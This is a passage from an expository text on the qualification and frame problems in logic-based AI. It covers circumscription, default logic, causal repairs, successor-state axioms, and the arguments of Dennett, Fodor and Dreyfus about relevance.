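The boat is now abnormal in every situation that fits the facts, so the second fact no longer applies and the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat is usable. It does not conclude that the boat is unusable, because no rule covers how abnormal boats behave, and a boat with a slow leak may well get across. The program would need another rule to conclude that leaky boats fail.

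The program also stops concluding that the boat has oars, because the leak has already made the boat abnormal and missing oars would add no further abnormality. It would be strange for a person to start doubting the oars on hearing about the hull. McCarthy avoids this problem in his 1986 paper by minimizing the abnormality of different aspects of a thing. If leaks make the hull abnormal and missing oars make the rowing gear abnormal, the program can still conclude that a leaking boat has oars.

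Suppose instead that the report is about a sea monster in midstream. Unless somebody has also supplied a rule connecting sea monsters with abnormal boats, the program can store the report and still conclude that the boat is usable. But if the program learns only that the boat turned out to be unusable, it can infer that something about the boat was abnormal, even though no listed obstacle explains it. A rule that all rowboats are usable would contradict the observation. The abnormality predicate thus lets the program take account of an obstacle that nobody had thought of, once that obstacle has stopped the boat.

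McCarthy wrote in 1977 that circumscription yields "just conjectures" and sometimes even introduces inconsistency. He thought that it accounts for some human errors as well as some successes. In 1980 he added that the conclusion about the boat is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In a similar example, a program has to move a block and circumscribes whatever might prevent this. He wrote that whether the resulting list of obstacles is the true one depends on "how good the program was in finding all the relevant statements". As a precaution, the program could make its plan and then look for further facts before carrying it out.

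McCarthy also noticed that the result of circumscription depends on vocabulary. People can describe the same stack of blocks by saying which block is on which, which is above which, or how high each one is. Circumscription can lead to different conclusions from each description because it minimizes different predicates. In 1977 he had called "completely unstudied" the question of when it is plausible to conjecture that the known things are all there are. An engineer with a list of hazards would most want this question answered, and the circumscription formula does not answer it. McCarthy also did not think that probabilities would remove the need for such conjectures, because people settle on the normal case before they have thought of the sea monster.

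### Reiter's default rules

Reiter published a different method in the same journal issue as McCarthy's 1980 paper. In his default logic, a reasoner may draw certain conclusions as long as they are consistent with everything else it accepts. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II* (1988), write the default rule for obstacles like this, where a is an action and s a situation:

: not Disabled(a, s) / not Disabled(a, s)

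The part between the colon and the stroke is what must be consistent, and the part after the stroke is the conclusion. The rule therefore means "if it is consistent to assume that nothing disables the action, conclude that nothing does". A default can also have a prerequisite before the colon, such as "b is a rowboat", but this one has none. The program also needs ordinary rules, for example that a leak disables crossing by boat, and that a crossing succeeds if its stated preconditions hold and nothing disables it. With no leak on record, the default applies and the program concludes that the crossing will succeed. Once someone reports a leak, the facts entail that the crossing is disabled, so the default no longer applies.

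A reasoner who applies as many defaults as consistency allows reaches a set of conclusions that Reiter called an extension. When defaults conflict, there can be several extensions, depending on which default the reasoner applies first. A cautious reasoner accepts only the conclusions that all of them share.

Defaults and circumscription treat unnamed things differently. McCarthy's example is a default that one block is not on another unless someone has said that it is. This default lets us conclude of each individual block that it is not on block A, but it does not let us conclude that there are no blocks on A. Circumscription does, because its formula begins "for every x". To reach the same conclusion with defaults, someone would have to add a separate default that a block is clear. Circumscription is therefore better suited to ruling out unnamed additions to a list, though its conclusion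 is only as good as the conjecture it rests on.

Default logic has an advantage when a mere possibility should affect what someone does. Suppose a traveller wants to cross railway tracks and a train may be coming. A sensible rule is that crossing is unsafe if the facts are consistent with a train being on the tracks. The traveller should take the bridge but should not conclude that there is a train, especially if the aim is to catch it at a station on the far side, since someone who believed it had already arrived might give up and go home. Reiter's rules can express this because the condition that must be consistent (a train is on the tracks) can differ from the conclusion (crossing is unsafe). McCarthy conceded that circumscription might not handle the case completely satisfactorily. Under a similar rule for the boat, people would have a reason to stay ashore whenever a leak had not been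 ruled out, and if the rule covered every conceivable obstacle, they would never leave.

### The potato in the tailpipe

Minimizing abnormality seemed to solve the boat example, but it can fail when one action creates an obstacle to another. Thielscher shows this in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (1996) with a car example that Ginsberg and Smith trace back to McCarthy. A potato in the tailpipe stops the engine from starting. Drivers do not check for potatoes, but a program that treated the absence of a potato as an ordinary precondition would have to check every time. Even checking would not be enough, since someone could put a potato in the tailpipe while the driver walks round to the front door.

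Suppose that a prankster puts a potato in the tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Either action may fail if something abnormal prevents it. For instance, the potato may be too heavy to lift. Nothing suggests that it is, so we expect the potato to go in and the engine not to start. But two different outcomes are minimal:

| | Inserting the potato | Starting the engine | What is abnormal |
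|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | succeeds | fails | the attempt to start |
| Anomalous outcome | fails | succeeds | the attempt to insert |

In the second outcome, something unexplained keeps the potato out, so nothing causes the engine to fail. Each outcome contains one abnormality that the other lacks, so minimizing abnormalities does not favor either one. The program can conclude only that one of the two actions will fail. Logicians call a situation that satisfies a set of sentences a model of that set, and they call unwanted minimal situations like this one anomalous models. A similar difficulty arose in the database example of the student J. Brown, whose status as a non-major depended on which list people closed first.

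Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* (2001) credits Vladimir Lifschitz with discovering the defect in 1987 and gives an example in which its effects are worse. A robot has some glue and two clear blocks, A and B, with A on the table. The robot should be able to move A onto B. It should also be able to glue A to the table, and after that it should be unable to move A. Minimizing abnormality supports none of these three predictions. In one minimal situation, A is immovable from the start for no reason, so the robot can neither move it nor glue it down, and gluing causes no abnormality later. In others, the gripper is broken or the glue is unusable. Even if the robot never glues anything, a rule about what gluing would do is enough to stop the program from concluding that the robot can move the block now. Every action is impossible in at least one minimal situation, which leaves the robot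 "paralyzed", in Thielscher's word.

He argues that minimization goes wrong because it ignores causes. Putting a potato in the tailpipe explains why the engine fails, but nothing explains why the potato would not go in. His repair assumes that nothing is abnormal at the beginning and allows abnormalities to arise later when an action causes them. In the car example it works as follows:

1. At the start there is no potato in the pipe, the pipe is clear, the potato is not too heavy, and nothing abnormal prevents either action.
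2. The prankster inserts the potato, and the direct effect is that there is a potato in the pipe.
3. A causal rule says that a potato in the pipe causes the pipe to be clogged.
4. Another causal rule says that a clogged pipe causes the engine to be unable to start.

The program compares possible histories only by the abnormalities in their initial states. The expected history starts with none, while the anomalous one must begin with an abnormality such as an overweight potato. The program therefore selects the expected history and predicts that the engine will not start. The engine's failure does not count against that history, because an action caused it.

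Thielscher also distinguishes an unlikely obstacle from one that is a real possibility. In an example from Erik Sandewall, someone parks in a neighbourhood where a "tail pipe marauder" is at work, so waiting may or may not leave a potato in the pipe. An earlier method by Yoav Shoham assumes there are no abnormalities unless they can be proved, giving priority to earlier times. It handles the prankster correctly, but predicts that the car will start after a wait in the marauder's street, because nobody can prove that there is a potato. Thielscher's method makes no prediction in this case. The difference matters to a safety engineer, who should not treat a hazard that an action makes quite possible the same way as one that nobody has reason to expect.

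The causal method can also explain failures. In one of Thielscher's examples, the engine cannot start if and only if the pipe is clogged, the tank is empty, the battery is low or there is an engine problem. If the engine fails to start and the driver knows that the pipe is clear and there is petrol, the program concludes that the battery is low or there is an engine problem. The words "only if" make the rule a closure axiom for the causes of failure. Thielscher says that such a list contains the causes the agent knows of, so the diagnosis is only as reliable as the agent's knowledge.

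If the engine fails although every listed cause is absent, his program records a "miraculous" disqualification, meaning a failure that even an assumed abnormality cannot explain. It does this only as a last resort. The 2001 version adds abnormalities with an unspecified outside cause, as well as accidents, which do not normally recur. A robot that drops a block can first treat the drop as an accident and try again, then conclude after a second failure that it cannot carry the block. The robot's designer has to supply this order of preference. A programming language based on the method has been used to control robots.

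### Obstacles derived from general constraints

Ginsberg and Smith had taken a different approach in 1988. They noticed that many obstacles to an action are instances of a few general facts about the world. In a room with n blocks, each block cannot move to the n − 1 places occupied by the others. A program that stores every such obstacle separately needs 90 entries for ten blocks and 9,900 for a hundred. All of them follow from the constraint that two things cannot be in the same place.

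Writing the obstacles out by hand also gets complicated. The condition "another block is in the way" works until someone joins blocks A and B with a rod. Moving A to B's place then pushes B along, so B is no longer in the way. Whoever writes the list has to add "unless the two are connected", and then another exception for when a third block stops B from moving.

Their method dispenses with these additions. For each kind of action, someone marks which general constraints can block it. The program sets these constraints aside, works out what the action would bring about, and then checks whether the result violates any of them. If it does, the action is blocked. For moving block A, with the constraint that two blocks cannot share a place, the results are:

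| Arrangement | Result with the constraint set aside | Can A move? |
|---|---|---|
| B stands where A is to go | A and B share a place | no |
| A rod joins A to B | A takes B's place and B moves along | yes |
| A rod joins A to B, with C behind B | B and C share a place | no |
| A pulley draws B towards A, and A is to move halfway | A and B meet in the middle | no |

The check takes almost no extra computing time when the action turns out to be possible. To predict what the action will change, the program already has to find every proof that the intended result conflicts with its present description of the world, and it can reuse those proofs to test the constraint. The list of markings has at most one entry for each pair of an action type and a constraint, whereas a list of separate obstacles can grow exponentially as the domain becomes more complex.

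This answers part of the critic's argument. A potato, a rag and packed snow can each stop a car from starting, and the critic could name many more such obstacles. But the single constraint that an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust covers all of them, including ones nobody has thought of. A finite list of general conditions can therefore cover an unlimited number of specific obstacles. The critic needs obstacles that fall outside every constraint on the list, and what the hawk left in the exhaust stack is arguably covered already.

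The general constraint does not, however, determine whether a potato stops the engine or the engine blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith point out that a potato in an exhaust nozzle of the space shuttle would surely not prevent a launch. Someone therefore has to mark which constraints can block which actions. The program must also be able to recognize that a potato blocks an exhaust. Some qualifications do not follow from any constraint in the database, for instance when a bookcase is too heavy for the robot or the robot can lift only one block at a time. Ginsberg and Smith think such cases are rare, because one can usually add a constraint such as "heavy objects cannot be moved". But then the list of constraints has to be complete, and their method provides no way to check that it is.

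Thielscher objects that deriving preconditions from constraints narrows McCarthy's problem. He argues that such preconditions must provably hold before a plan counts as correct, while McCarthy was concerned with conditions that people assume without proof. The objection does not fit Ginsberg and Smith's procedure very well, because their program blocks an action only when the recorded facts and constraints rule it out. If no potato in the tailpipe is recorded, the program assumes there is none, much as McCarthy's approach would.

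McCarthy suggested in 1977 that the frame problem, of stating what an action leaves unchanged, might be a subcase of the qualification problem, but he had not worked this out. Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, treats the two together using nested abnormality theories, which divide a description into blocks and minimize abnormality within each block instead of everywhere at once. Kartha describes the treatment as simple, and it is still based on McCarthy's circumscription. Kvarnström and Doherty (2000), in *Tackling the Qualification Problem Using Fluent Dependency Constraints*, offer another treatment based on constraints that relate changing facts to one another.

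### What counts as a solution

Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties within the qualification problem. An action may have too many qualifications to write down, it may have too many to check each time, and some may be impossible to express in the language. They try to solve the first two and say they will not consider the third.

The logicians made progress on writing qualifications down. With an abnormality predicate or a default, an author can state a usable rule and add exceptions later without rewriting it. The causal repairs make the rule give sensible predictions when one action interferes with another. Progress on checking qualifications has been less consistent. Ginsberg and Smith's method takes little computation when the obstacles follow from constraints. Thielscher left the computational side of his own approach open. His program may assume that nothing is abnormal,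 but an ordinary reasoning system has to confirm that the assumption is consistent, which requires considering every listed obstacle. He suggested that some parallel architecture might avoid the check.

These methods deal very well with exceptions that people have thought of, but they do not find missing ones. Suppose that a car will not start because the transmitter in its key is dead, and that the program has only Thielscher's four causes of failure. If the pipe is clear and there is petrol in the tank, the program will wrongly diagnose a fault in the battery or the engine. If a mechanic then finds both in order, the program will record a miracle. Because it assumes as few miracles as possible, it will also predict that the engine will start if the driver waits a moment and tries again. This prediction follows correctly from an incomplete list of causes. Once somebody adds "dead key" to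 the list, the same program will no longer predict that the car will start when the key is known to be dead, and it can include the key among the possible causes when the engine fails to start.

Citing this work as proof that the list of qualifications can or cannot be completed is therefore misleading. McCarthy gave examples and a reason for leaving the list open, but no theorem about its length. His successors found ways to reason well with an open list, and none tried to show that a particular list was complete. Thielscher writes that it is "usually impossible" to list in advance every conceivable reason why an action may fail, and he designed his theory for this situation.

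The remaining difficulty is that the language may be too poor, and Ginsberg and Smith doubt that a more detailed one would solve the problem. They consider describing a moving block by forces and accelerations, so that a program could work out what happens when it hits another block. They expect the same problem to return at this level unless the description is so detailed that no action described in it can ever fail. The laws of mechanics fit on a page and apply to a leak, a broken oar and a falling cow turd. But to predict from them whether the boat will get across, a planner would need to know about everything that could reach it.

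## How the frame problem was solved by assuming a complete list of causes

If the boat gets across, the travellers will assume that their red suitcase is still red. A program that draws only the conclusions its premises entail cannot infer this unless someone has given it a premise about suitcases and crossings. McCarthy and Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. In his working notes, *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* (1980), McCarthy traces the name to the idea that independent aspects of the world might be attached to something like a physicist's frame of reference.

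### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules about the effects of actions:

1. After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
2. After Move(x, p), object x is in place p.

At the start, object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect A to still be blue, but the rules for painting and moving entail only that it is in the garden. Both rules would also be true if A turned green on its way through the door, because it was blue right after the painting and reached the garden after the move.

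The obvious remedy is to add frame axioms, sentences that state what an action leaves unchanged. Two are enough here, one saying that moving an object does not change its colour and one saying that painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties alone, so a description with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 100 properties, if each action changes two properties, 9,800 of the 10,000 pairs need frame axioms. Adding another action means writing about a hundred more. *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* gives a figure about twice as high, because a property that is either true or false needs one axiom for staying true and another for staying false.

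Frame axioms can also be false. If someone moves A into a pot of paint, its colour changes, so the axiom that moving an object doesn't change its colour needs an exception.

### The law of inertia and the Yale shooting problem

People assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless they have evidence to the contrary, rather than learning thousands of frame axioms. This default is called the common sense law of inertia. Ordinary entailment is monotonic, so it cannot express a default with open-ended exceptions. *On Reasoning by Default* (Reiter, 1978) lists the law of inertia alongside the closed-world assumption in a survey of such defaults. The law of inertia treats an unlisted change as one that does not happen, much as the closed-world assumption treats an unlisted flight as nonexistent.

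McCarthy proposed formalizing inertia with the abnormality predicate he had used for boats and birds. Under his rule, a fact true before an event remains true afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription would then minimize abnormalities, and therefore changes.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very small example, now called the Yale shooting problem after their university. It has four axioms:

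1. At the start, a certain person is alive.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting makes the person dead, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shooting.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event persists through it.

Someone loads the gun, waits a while and shoots. We expect the person to die, since no axiom mentions any effect of waiting. But two different histories are minimal:

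| | Expected history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| What is abnormal | being alive, with respect to the shooting | being loaded, with respect to the waiting |

Hanks and McDermott reach the unintended history by reasoning backwards. If nothing abnormal happens in the shooting, the person survives. By the third axiom, the gun was therefore not loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality. As with the prankster's potato, neither history is preferred over the other, and the program can conclude only that the person ends up dead or alive.

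Hanks and McDermott found that Reiter's default logic and a third logic, one of McDermott's, gave the same two histories as circumscription, so the failure was not specific to it.

Hanks and McDermott discussed two repairs. Shoham's method, which gives priority to earlier times, prefers the later abnormality and so rules out the unloading. Lifschitz's method lets an author write the preferred order into circumscription itself. Hanks and McDermott thought that such repairs lost what had made circumscription attractive. It was meant to be a simple addition that would work for any problem, but now somebody had to know the right answer and choose an ordering that produced it. They also noted that the preference for late abnormalities could be wrong. If several years had passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to think that the gun was no longer loaded.

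### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no nonmonotonic logic, which he described in the paper's title as "a simple solution (sometimes)". He combined two existing ideas. As *Reasoning about Action* (2011) recounts, Edwin Pednault had found a systematic way to generate frame axioms from effect rules, and Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert had written axioms that cover all actions at once.

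Some notation makes the method exact. Let s be a situation, a an action, and do(a, s) the situation that results from doing a in s. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ∃d means "there is a d such that". For each property F, the author does the following:

1. Collect every way in which an action can make F true. Call the combined condition γ⁺(a, s).
2. Collect every way in which an action can make F false. Call this condition γ⁻(a, s).
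3. Assume that these are all the ways in which F can change.
4. Write one successor-state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. (The axiom applies to actions that are possible in s, and no action may make F both true and false.)

For colour, the only listed way of giving x the colour c is to paint it that colour, and the only listed way of ending it is to paint x another colour. The axiom is therefore:

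Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))

The red object, A, starts in the house. After Paint(A, Blue), the first half of the axiom makes A blue. A is no longer red, because it has been painted a different colour. The next action, Move(A, Garden), is not a painting action, so the second half applies and A stays blue. A similar axiom for position keeps A in the house during the painting and puts it in the garden after the move. As *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) notes, the method also requires a theory of when two actions are equal, so that the program can distinguish moving from painting.

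A description with 100 properties needs 100 successor-state axioms instead of some 9,800 frame axioms. Another 100 axioms state when each action is possible, which brings the total to about 200. One axiom can replace so many because it refers to every action a, so the 98 or 99 actions that have no effect on colour don't need separate axioms. *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* notes that the axiom for a property can become very complicated if many actions affect it. That complexity seems unavoidable, since any method has to state the effects somewhere.

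Successor-state axioms also let a program answer questions about the future by working backwards to the present, a procedure called regression. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) gives the example of a switch that an action toggles. The switch is up after two toggles if and only if it was down after the first, and it was down after the first if and only if it was up at the start. The program has then reduced the question to one about the initial situation, which it can answer with ordinary logic.

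Applied to the Yale example, the method gives these two axioms:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ Loaded(s)

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = Shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The gun was loaded before the wait, so by the first axiom it is still loaded afterwards. The shot is then fatal by the second axiom. The unintended history contradicts the first axiom, so no preference among histories is needed.

### What the completeness assumption adds

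Hanks and McDermott's four axioms do not mention that shooting uses up ammunition, so the list of causes included no way of unloading the gun. The successor-state axiom for the gun therefore entails that the gun is still loaded after any number of shots. This conclusion is false, and it did not follow until Reiter's third step, because the axioms had left the question open.

The effect rules entail that A keeps its colour only when we add the third step, the assumption that the listed causes are complete. The same assumption lets us infer that if A was red and no longer is, someone must have painted it. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) points out that the assumption is implicit in the axioms. It enters with the "only if" half of "if and only if", as it does in Clark's completion of a database. When there are no constraints with indirect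 effects, circumscription with suitable priorities yields the same axioms.

Brachman and Levesque (2003) start from the rules that dropping a fragile object breaks it and that repairing an object makes it unbroken. An axiom stating that these are the only ways Broken( ) can change entails that an intact vase survives a blow from a hammer. To account for hammers later, an author has to replace the axiom with a longer one rather than just add a rule, as with Reiter's closed database.

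The philosopher Eric Lormand objected in *Frame Problem* (1998) that the method avoids huge numbers of axioms only by using "hugely and implausibly bold" ones, which assume, for example, that all the possible causes of a certain kind of effect are known. This is partly unfair, because the 9,800 frame axioms were bold too. For the 100 listed actions, the full set of frame axioms and effect rules has the same consequences as the successor-state axioms, so both are equally wrong about moving things into pots of paint.

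Frame axioms and successor-state axioms differ over actions that nobody has listed. If someone leaves A in the sun for a year and the description has no such action, the frame axioms don't determine whether A fades. A successor-state axiom covers every action, so it entails that A will not fade. In their lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list "no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events" among the limitations of the formalism. This restriction is similar to domain closure, but concerns events instead of individuals.

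Whether the assumption is justified depends on the subject. McCarthy's notes contain an axiom of this kind for computer programs, under which assigning a value to one variable leaves every other variable unchanged. That is reasonable for a simple programming language, because its designers decided what assignment does. McCarthy contrasts this with scientific models, which leave out whatever their makers chose not to represent. A model of gravity in the solar system can predict the positions of the planets for hundreds of thousands of years, but everyone knows that an unobserved body the size of a planet might arrive from outside and make the predictions wrong. On his account, people know this from common sense reasoning outside the model.

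Schubert had acknowledged the same limit. His axioms in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* state that if a given property changed, one of a specified set of actions must have caused it. He suggested that the lack of any uniform strategy for deciding which agents can affect which properties might be an "ultimate limitation", and he thought probabilistic methods looked promising for this problem. His axioms and Reiter's show what follows from a complete list of causes, but whoever writes the axioms has to get that list from somewhere else.

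### Minor qualifications

Reiter's axioms also need to know which actions are possible. For each action, an author writes an axiom of the form

Poss(a, s) ↔ π(a, s)

where π is the list of preconditions. A driver's list might be that the car has petrol and a charged battery. These are necessary for starting the engine but plainly not sufficient, since someone may have stolen the engine or put a potato in the tailpipe. Reiter's policy was to state the important qualifications and ignore the minor ones. He then treated the stated conditions as sufficient, which is a second completeness assumption.

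Ginsberg and Smith's program also assumes that minor preconditions hold, but it is supposed to change its prediction when it is told about a potato in the tailpipe. Reiter's axiom gives the same answer with or without the potato, because petrol and a charged battery are enough for Poss( ). Adding a rule that a potato makes starting impossible would contradict the axiom for any car that has all three. His method therefore sets the qualification problem aside, which is sensible in a controlled setting but risky where someone might tamper with the car.

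### Indirect effects

Listing the effects of even a familiar action is hard because many of them are indirect. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. McCarthy asks in his notes whether Pat's wife, car and clothes went along when Pat went from Palo Alto to Boston, and answers that it depends on whether Pat was taking a trip or moving permanently. The ramification problem is how to represent indirect effects without listing all of them for every action.

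A natural approach is to state a constraint that is always true and let the program work out the consequences. If everyone who is walking is alive, then an action that kills a walking person also stops the walking, so nobody has to list this effect separately for shooting, poisoning and drowning. But constraints cause a problem for Reiter's third step. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* notes that a constraint can contain hidden effects, in which case the list of effects is incomplete and the completeness assumption is false.

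Constraints can also produce the wrong effects. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, describes Aunt Agatha's living room, which is stuffy because a television and a bird cage block its two ventilation ducts. A robot moves the television to the floor. The room should become less stuffy, but a program that looks for the smallest change also finds an outcome in which a newspaper flies onto the cleared duct and the room stays stuffy. Both outcomes satisfy the constraints, and neither counts as a smaller change than the other. Winslett's remedy is to make the program prefer changes in stuffiness to changes of location.

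In *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, McCain and Turner (1995) argue that constraints leave out the direction of causation. In their example, a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Switch 1 is down, switch 2 is up, and the light is off. When someone flips switch 1 up, the constraint allows the light to go on, but it also allows switch 2 to flip down by itself and the light to stay off. McCain and Turner replace the constraint with causal rules, under which matching switches cause the light to be on and differing switches cause it to be off. No rule lets the light affect the switches, so switch 2 stays up and the light goes on.

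A program can also use causal rules to infer that an action is impossible. If being dead causes not walking, then nobody can make a dead person walk, because the person would have to be alive and the action does not make them alive. If the program treated "whoever walks is alive" only as a constraint, it could predict that making a dead person walk would bring them back to life.

It is not always clear from a constraint alone whether it rules out an action or gives the action indirect effects. In an example that McCain and Turner adapt from Fangzhen Lin and Reiter, an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and someone wants to paint the first one yellow. The decree should make this impossible, but a program that treats it as a source of indirect effects will predict that painting the first block changes the colour of the second. As in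 Ginsberg and Smith's method, someone has to mark the decree as a restriction on actions.

These methods let an author list general causal rules instead of every indirect effect, and programs can convert the rules into successor-state axioms. But the author must assume that the causal rules are complete. If no rule connects cups with spoons, the program will conclude that the spoon is still in the cupboard.

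### Is the frame problem a case of the qualification problem?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". That is right by Hayes's criterion. He wanted "some economical and principled way of succinctly saying what changes an action makes", and successor-state axioms provide one. Researchers have since extended them to time, simultaneous actions and agents with incomplete knowledge. Some computational work remained, because concise axioms do not make reasoning fast. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational problem, which Reiter's axioms solve, from the inferential problem of efficiently working out what stays the same. A program that carries all 100 properties through 50 actions by applying one axiom at a time needs 5,000 steps, most of which establish only that a property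 has not changed.

The verdict does not cover the problem of finding all the causes, which McCarthy thought was the larger one. In 1977 he had suggested that the frame problem might be a subcase of the qualification problem. He returned to the idea in his 1980 notes, writing that the frame problem "may be the left ear of the elephant", where the elephant is the qualification problem. Hayes thought the frame problem was separate and easier. McCarthy guessed that Hayes thought so because he believed he had already solved it with a different way of representing change, and left the question open.

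The frame problem can be read as a case of the qualification problem. Take the rule "a red object stays red". Its qualifications are the things that can stop an object from staying red, such as paint, bleach, sunlight and fire. In Reiter's axiom for colour, γ⁻ lists exactly these qualifications, and the completeness assumption is that no others exist. McCarthy's formalism treated the two problems alike, with one abnormality predicate for boats that fail to cross and another for facts that fail to persist.

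On this reading, Hayes was right that the technical problem is easier, because Reiter solved it without accounting for the potato. Reiter's solution is economical even if the list of causes is wrong, since an axiom built from half the causes of fading is just as short and easy to compute with. McCarthy's suggestion holds for the remaining part. Someone who wants the conclusion about the suitcase to be true, and not merely entailed, needs to know everything that can change its colour, which is as hard as knowing everything that can stop a boat.

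## The philosophical case that relevance has no fixed boundary

From the late 1970s, several philosophers argued that better notation would not help anyone list everything that can change a suitcase's colour, because nobody can fix in advance what is relevant to an action. They too called their problem the frame problem. Some of their arguments are about whether a list of relevant conditions can be complete, and others are about how a mind finds and uses what it already knows, which would be difficult even with a complete list.

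### Dennett's robots

In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. It knew the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not inferred that the bomb would come out with the battery. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The next model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

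Dennett starts from the premise that an agent has to act before it can examine everything it knows. To act well, it must use the few facts that matter and ignore the rest, but if it examines each fact to decide what to ignore, it saves no time. Dennett concludes that an intelligent agent needs a way to ignore most of its knowledge without looking through it first, and says he has no idea how to build this in. More axioms would not help, and he quotes Minsky's observation that, because ordinary logic is monotonic, axioms about relevance would leave all the useless conclusions in place and add "annoying statements about their irrelevancy".

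The robots can be in trouble even when they have all the information they need. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It assigns probability 0.7864 to the wheels making a noise, 0.999996 to the room containing no live elephants, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time. Dennett uses this case to distinguish the frame problem from the problem of induction, which is how to justify expectations about what we have not observed. We also cannot use his robots to show that a list of relevant facts is impossible to complete, because one of them knows everything it needs to and is still in trouble.

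Two other remarks in the essay bear more directly on completeness. Dennett points out that people say "other things being equal" to avoid listing those things, and that anyone who could list them would not need the phrase. That is often true, but people also use such phrases to abbreviate lists they could finish, such as the flights missing from a timetable. Dennett also doubts that all our knowledge could follow from a small set of axioms, because vast numbers of the facts we know do not entail one another. If he is right, a few general constraints like those Ginsberg and Smith used will not cover every obstacle, though the full list of obstacles could still be finite.

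McCarthy agreed with most of the essay. In his notes *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he suggested separating finding a plan from judging it. A "Missouri program", presumably named after the Show-Me State, would only check an argument that the robot should do something, and another program would have to produce that argument. The checker would avoid R2D1's endless sorting but not the qualification problem, because it would still have to decide whether to accept the premise that nothing else will go wrong.

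### Anything can bear on anything

Jerry Fodor's *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) contrasts thinking with seeing. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, so vision evidently does not use everything the viewer knows. Fodor says that higher thought, like scientific discovery, combines information from seemingly unrelated areas. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) gives an everyday example. The result of tonight's football game can bear on the seemingly unrelated question of whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, if the friend's team was playing and the friend drinks too much whenever it wins.

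Fodor's argument can be set out like this:

1. Given suitable background beliefs, any fact can bear on any question.
2. Background beliefs differ between people and change over time.
3. So nobody can mark off in advance the facts that bear on a question.

Fodor thought this was a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. The difficulty is explaining how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins, say, were the things to look up, and not simply how it could search so much information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion.

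According to premise 1, each fact would be relevant against some possible background. It does not follow that the actual background makes all facts relevant at once, or that a list of relevant facts would have to include everything. If the friend has given up drinking, we can infer nothing about the beer from the game. Chow also mentions that an itch on the left hand can bear on whether someone with the right superstition expects a promotion. But the itch affects only the expectation, while a carmaker wants to know what affects the car.

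Fodor's argument does support the more modest conclusion that nobody can tell that a list of relevant facts is complete just by thinking about the question. Whether an item belongs on the list depends on other facts, some of which may be unknown. This conclusion is close to step 3 of the open-world argument. *Contra Isotropy*, a study of method in cognitive science, rejects even Fodor's first premise. It traces the premise to a picture of the universe as a single connected causal system, and argues that the premise conflicts with how ordinary people and scientists successfully choose their assumptions.

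### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, argued that a program can't settle what is relevant by first identifying the background and then looking up what matters there, because the difficulty then lies in identifying the background. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and reach the shelf underneath, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) varies Dennett's story in a similar way. If the air outside the room were cold enough to freeze the bomb, pulling out the wagon would be safe, and the temperature, which the robot had ignored, would matter.

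Dreyfus's argument is that a program cannot get started on identifying its context:

1. Which features of a situation are relevant depends on the context.
2. A program can recognize a context only by its relevant features.
3. Which features are relevant for recognizing that context depends on a broader context.
4. So the program has to recognize the broader context first, and before that a still broader one, without end.

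Gryz illustrates this with two dots in a picture, which we can recognize as eyes only if we have already recognized a face.

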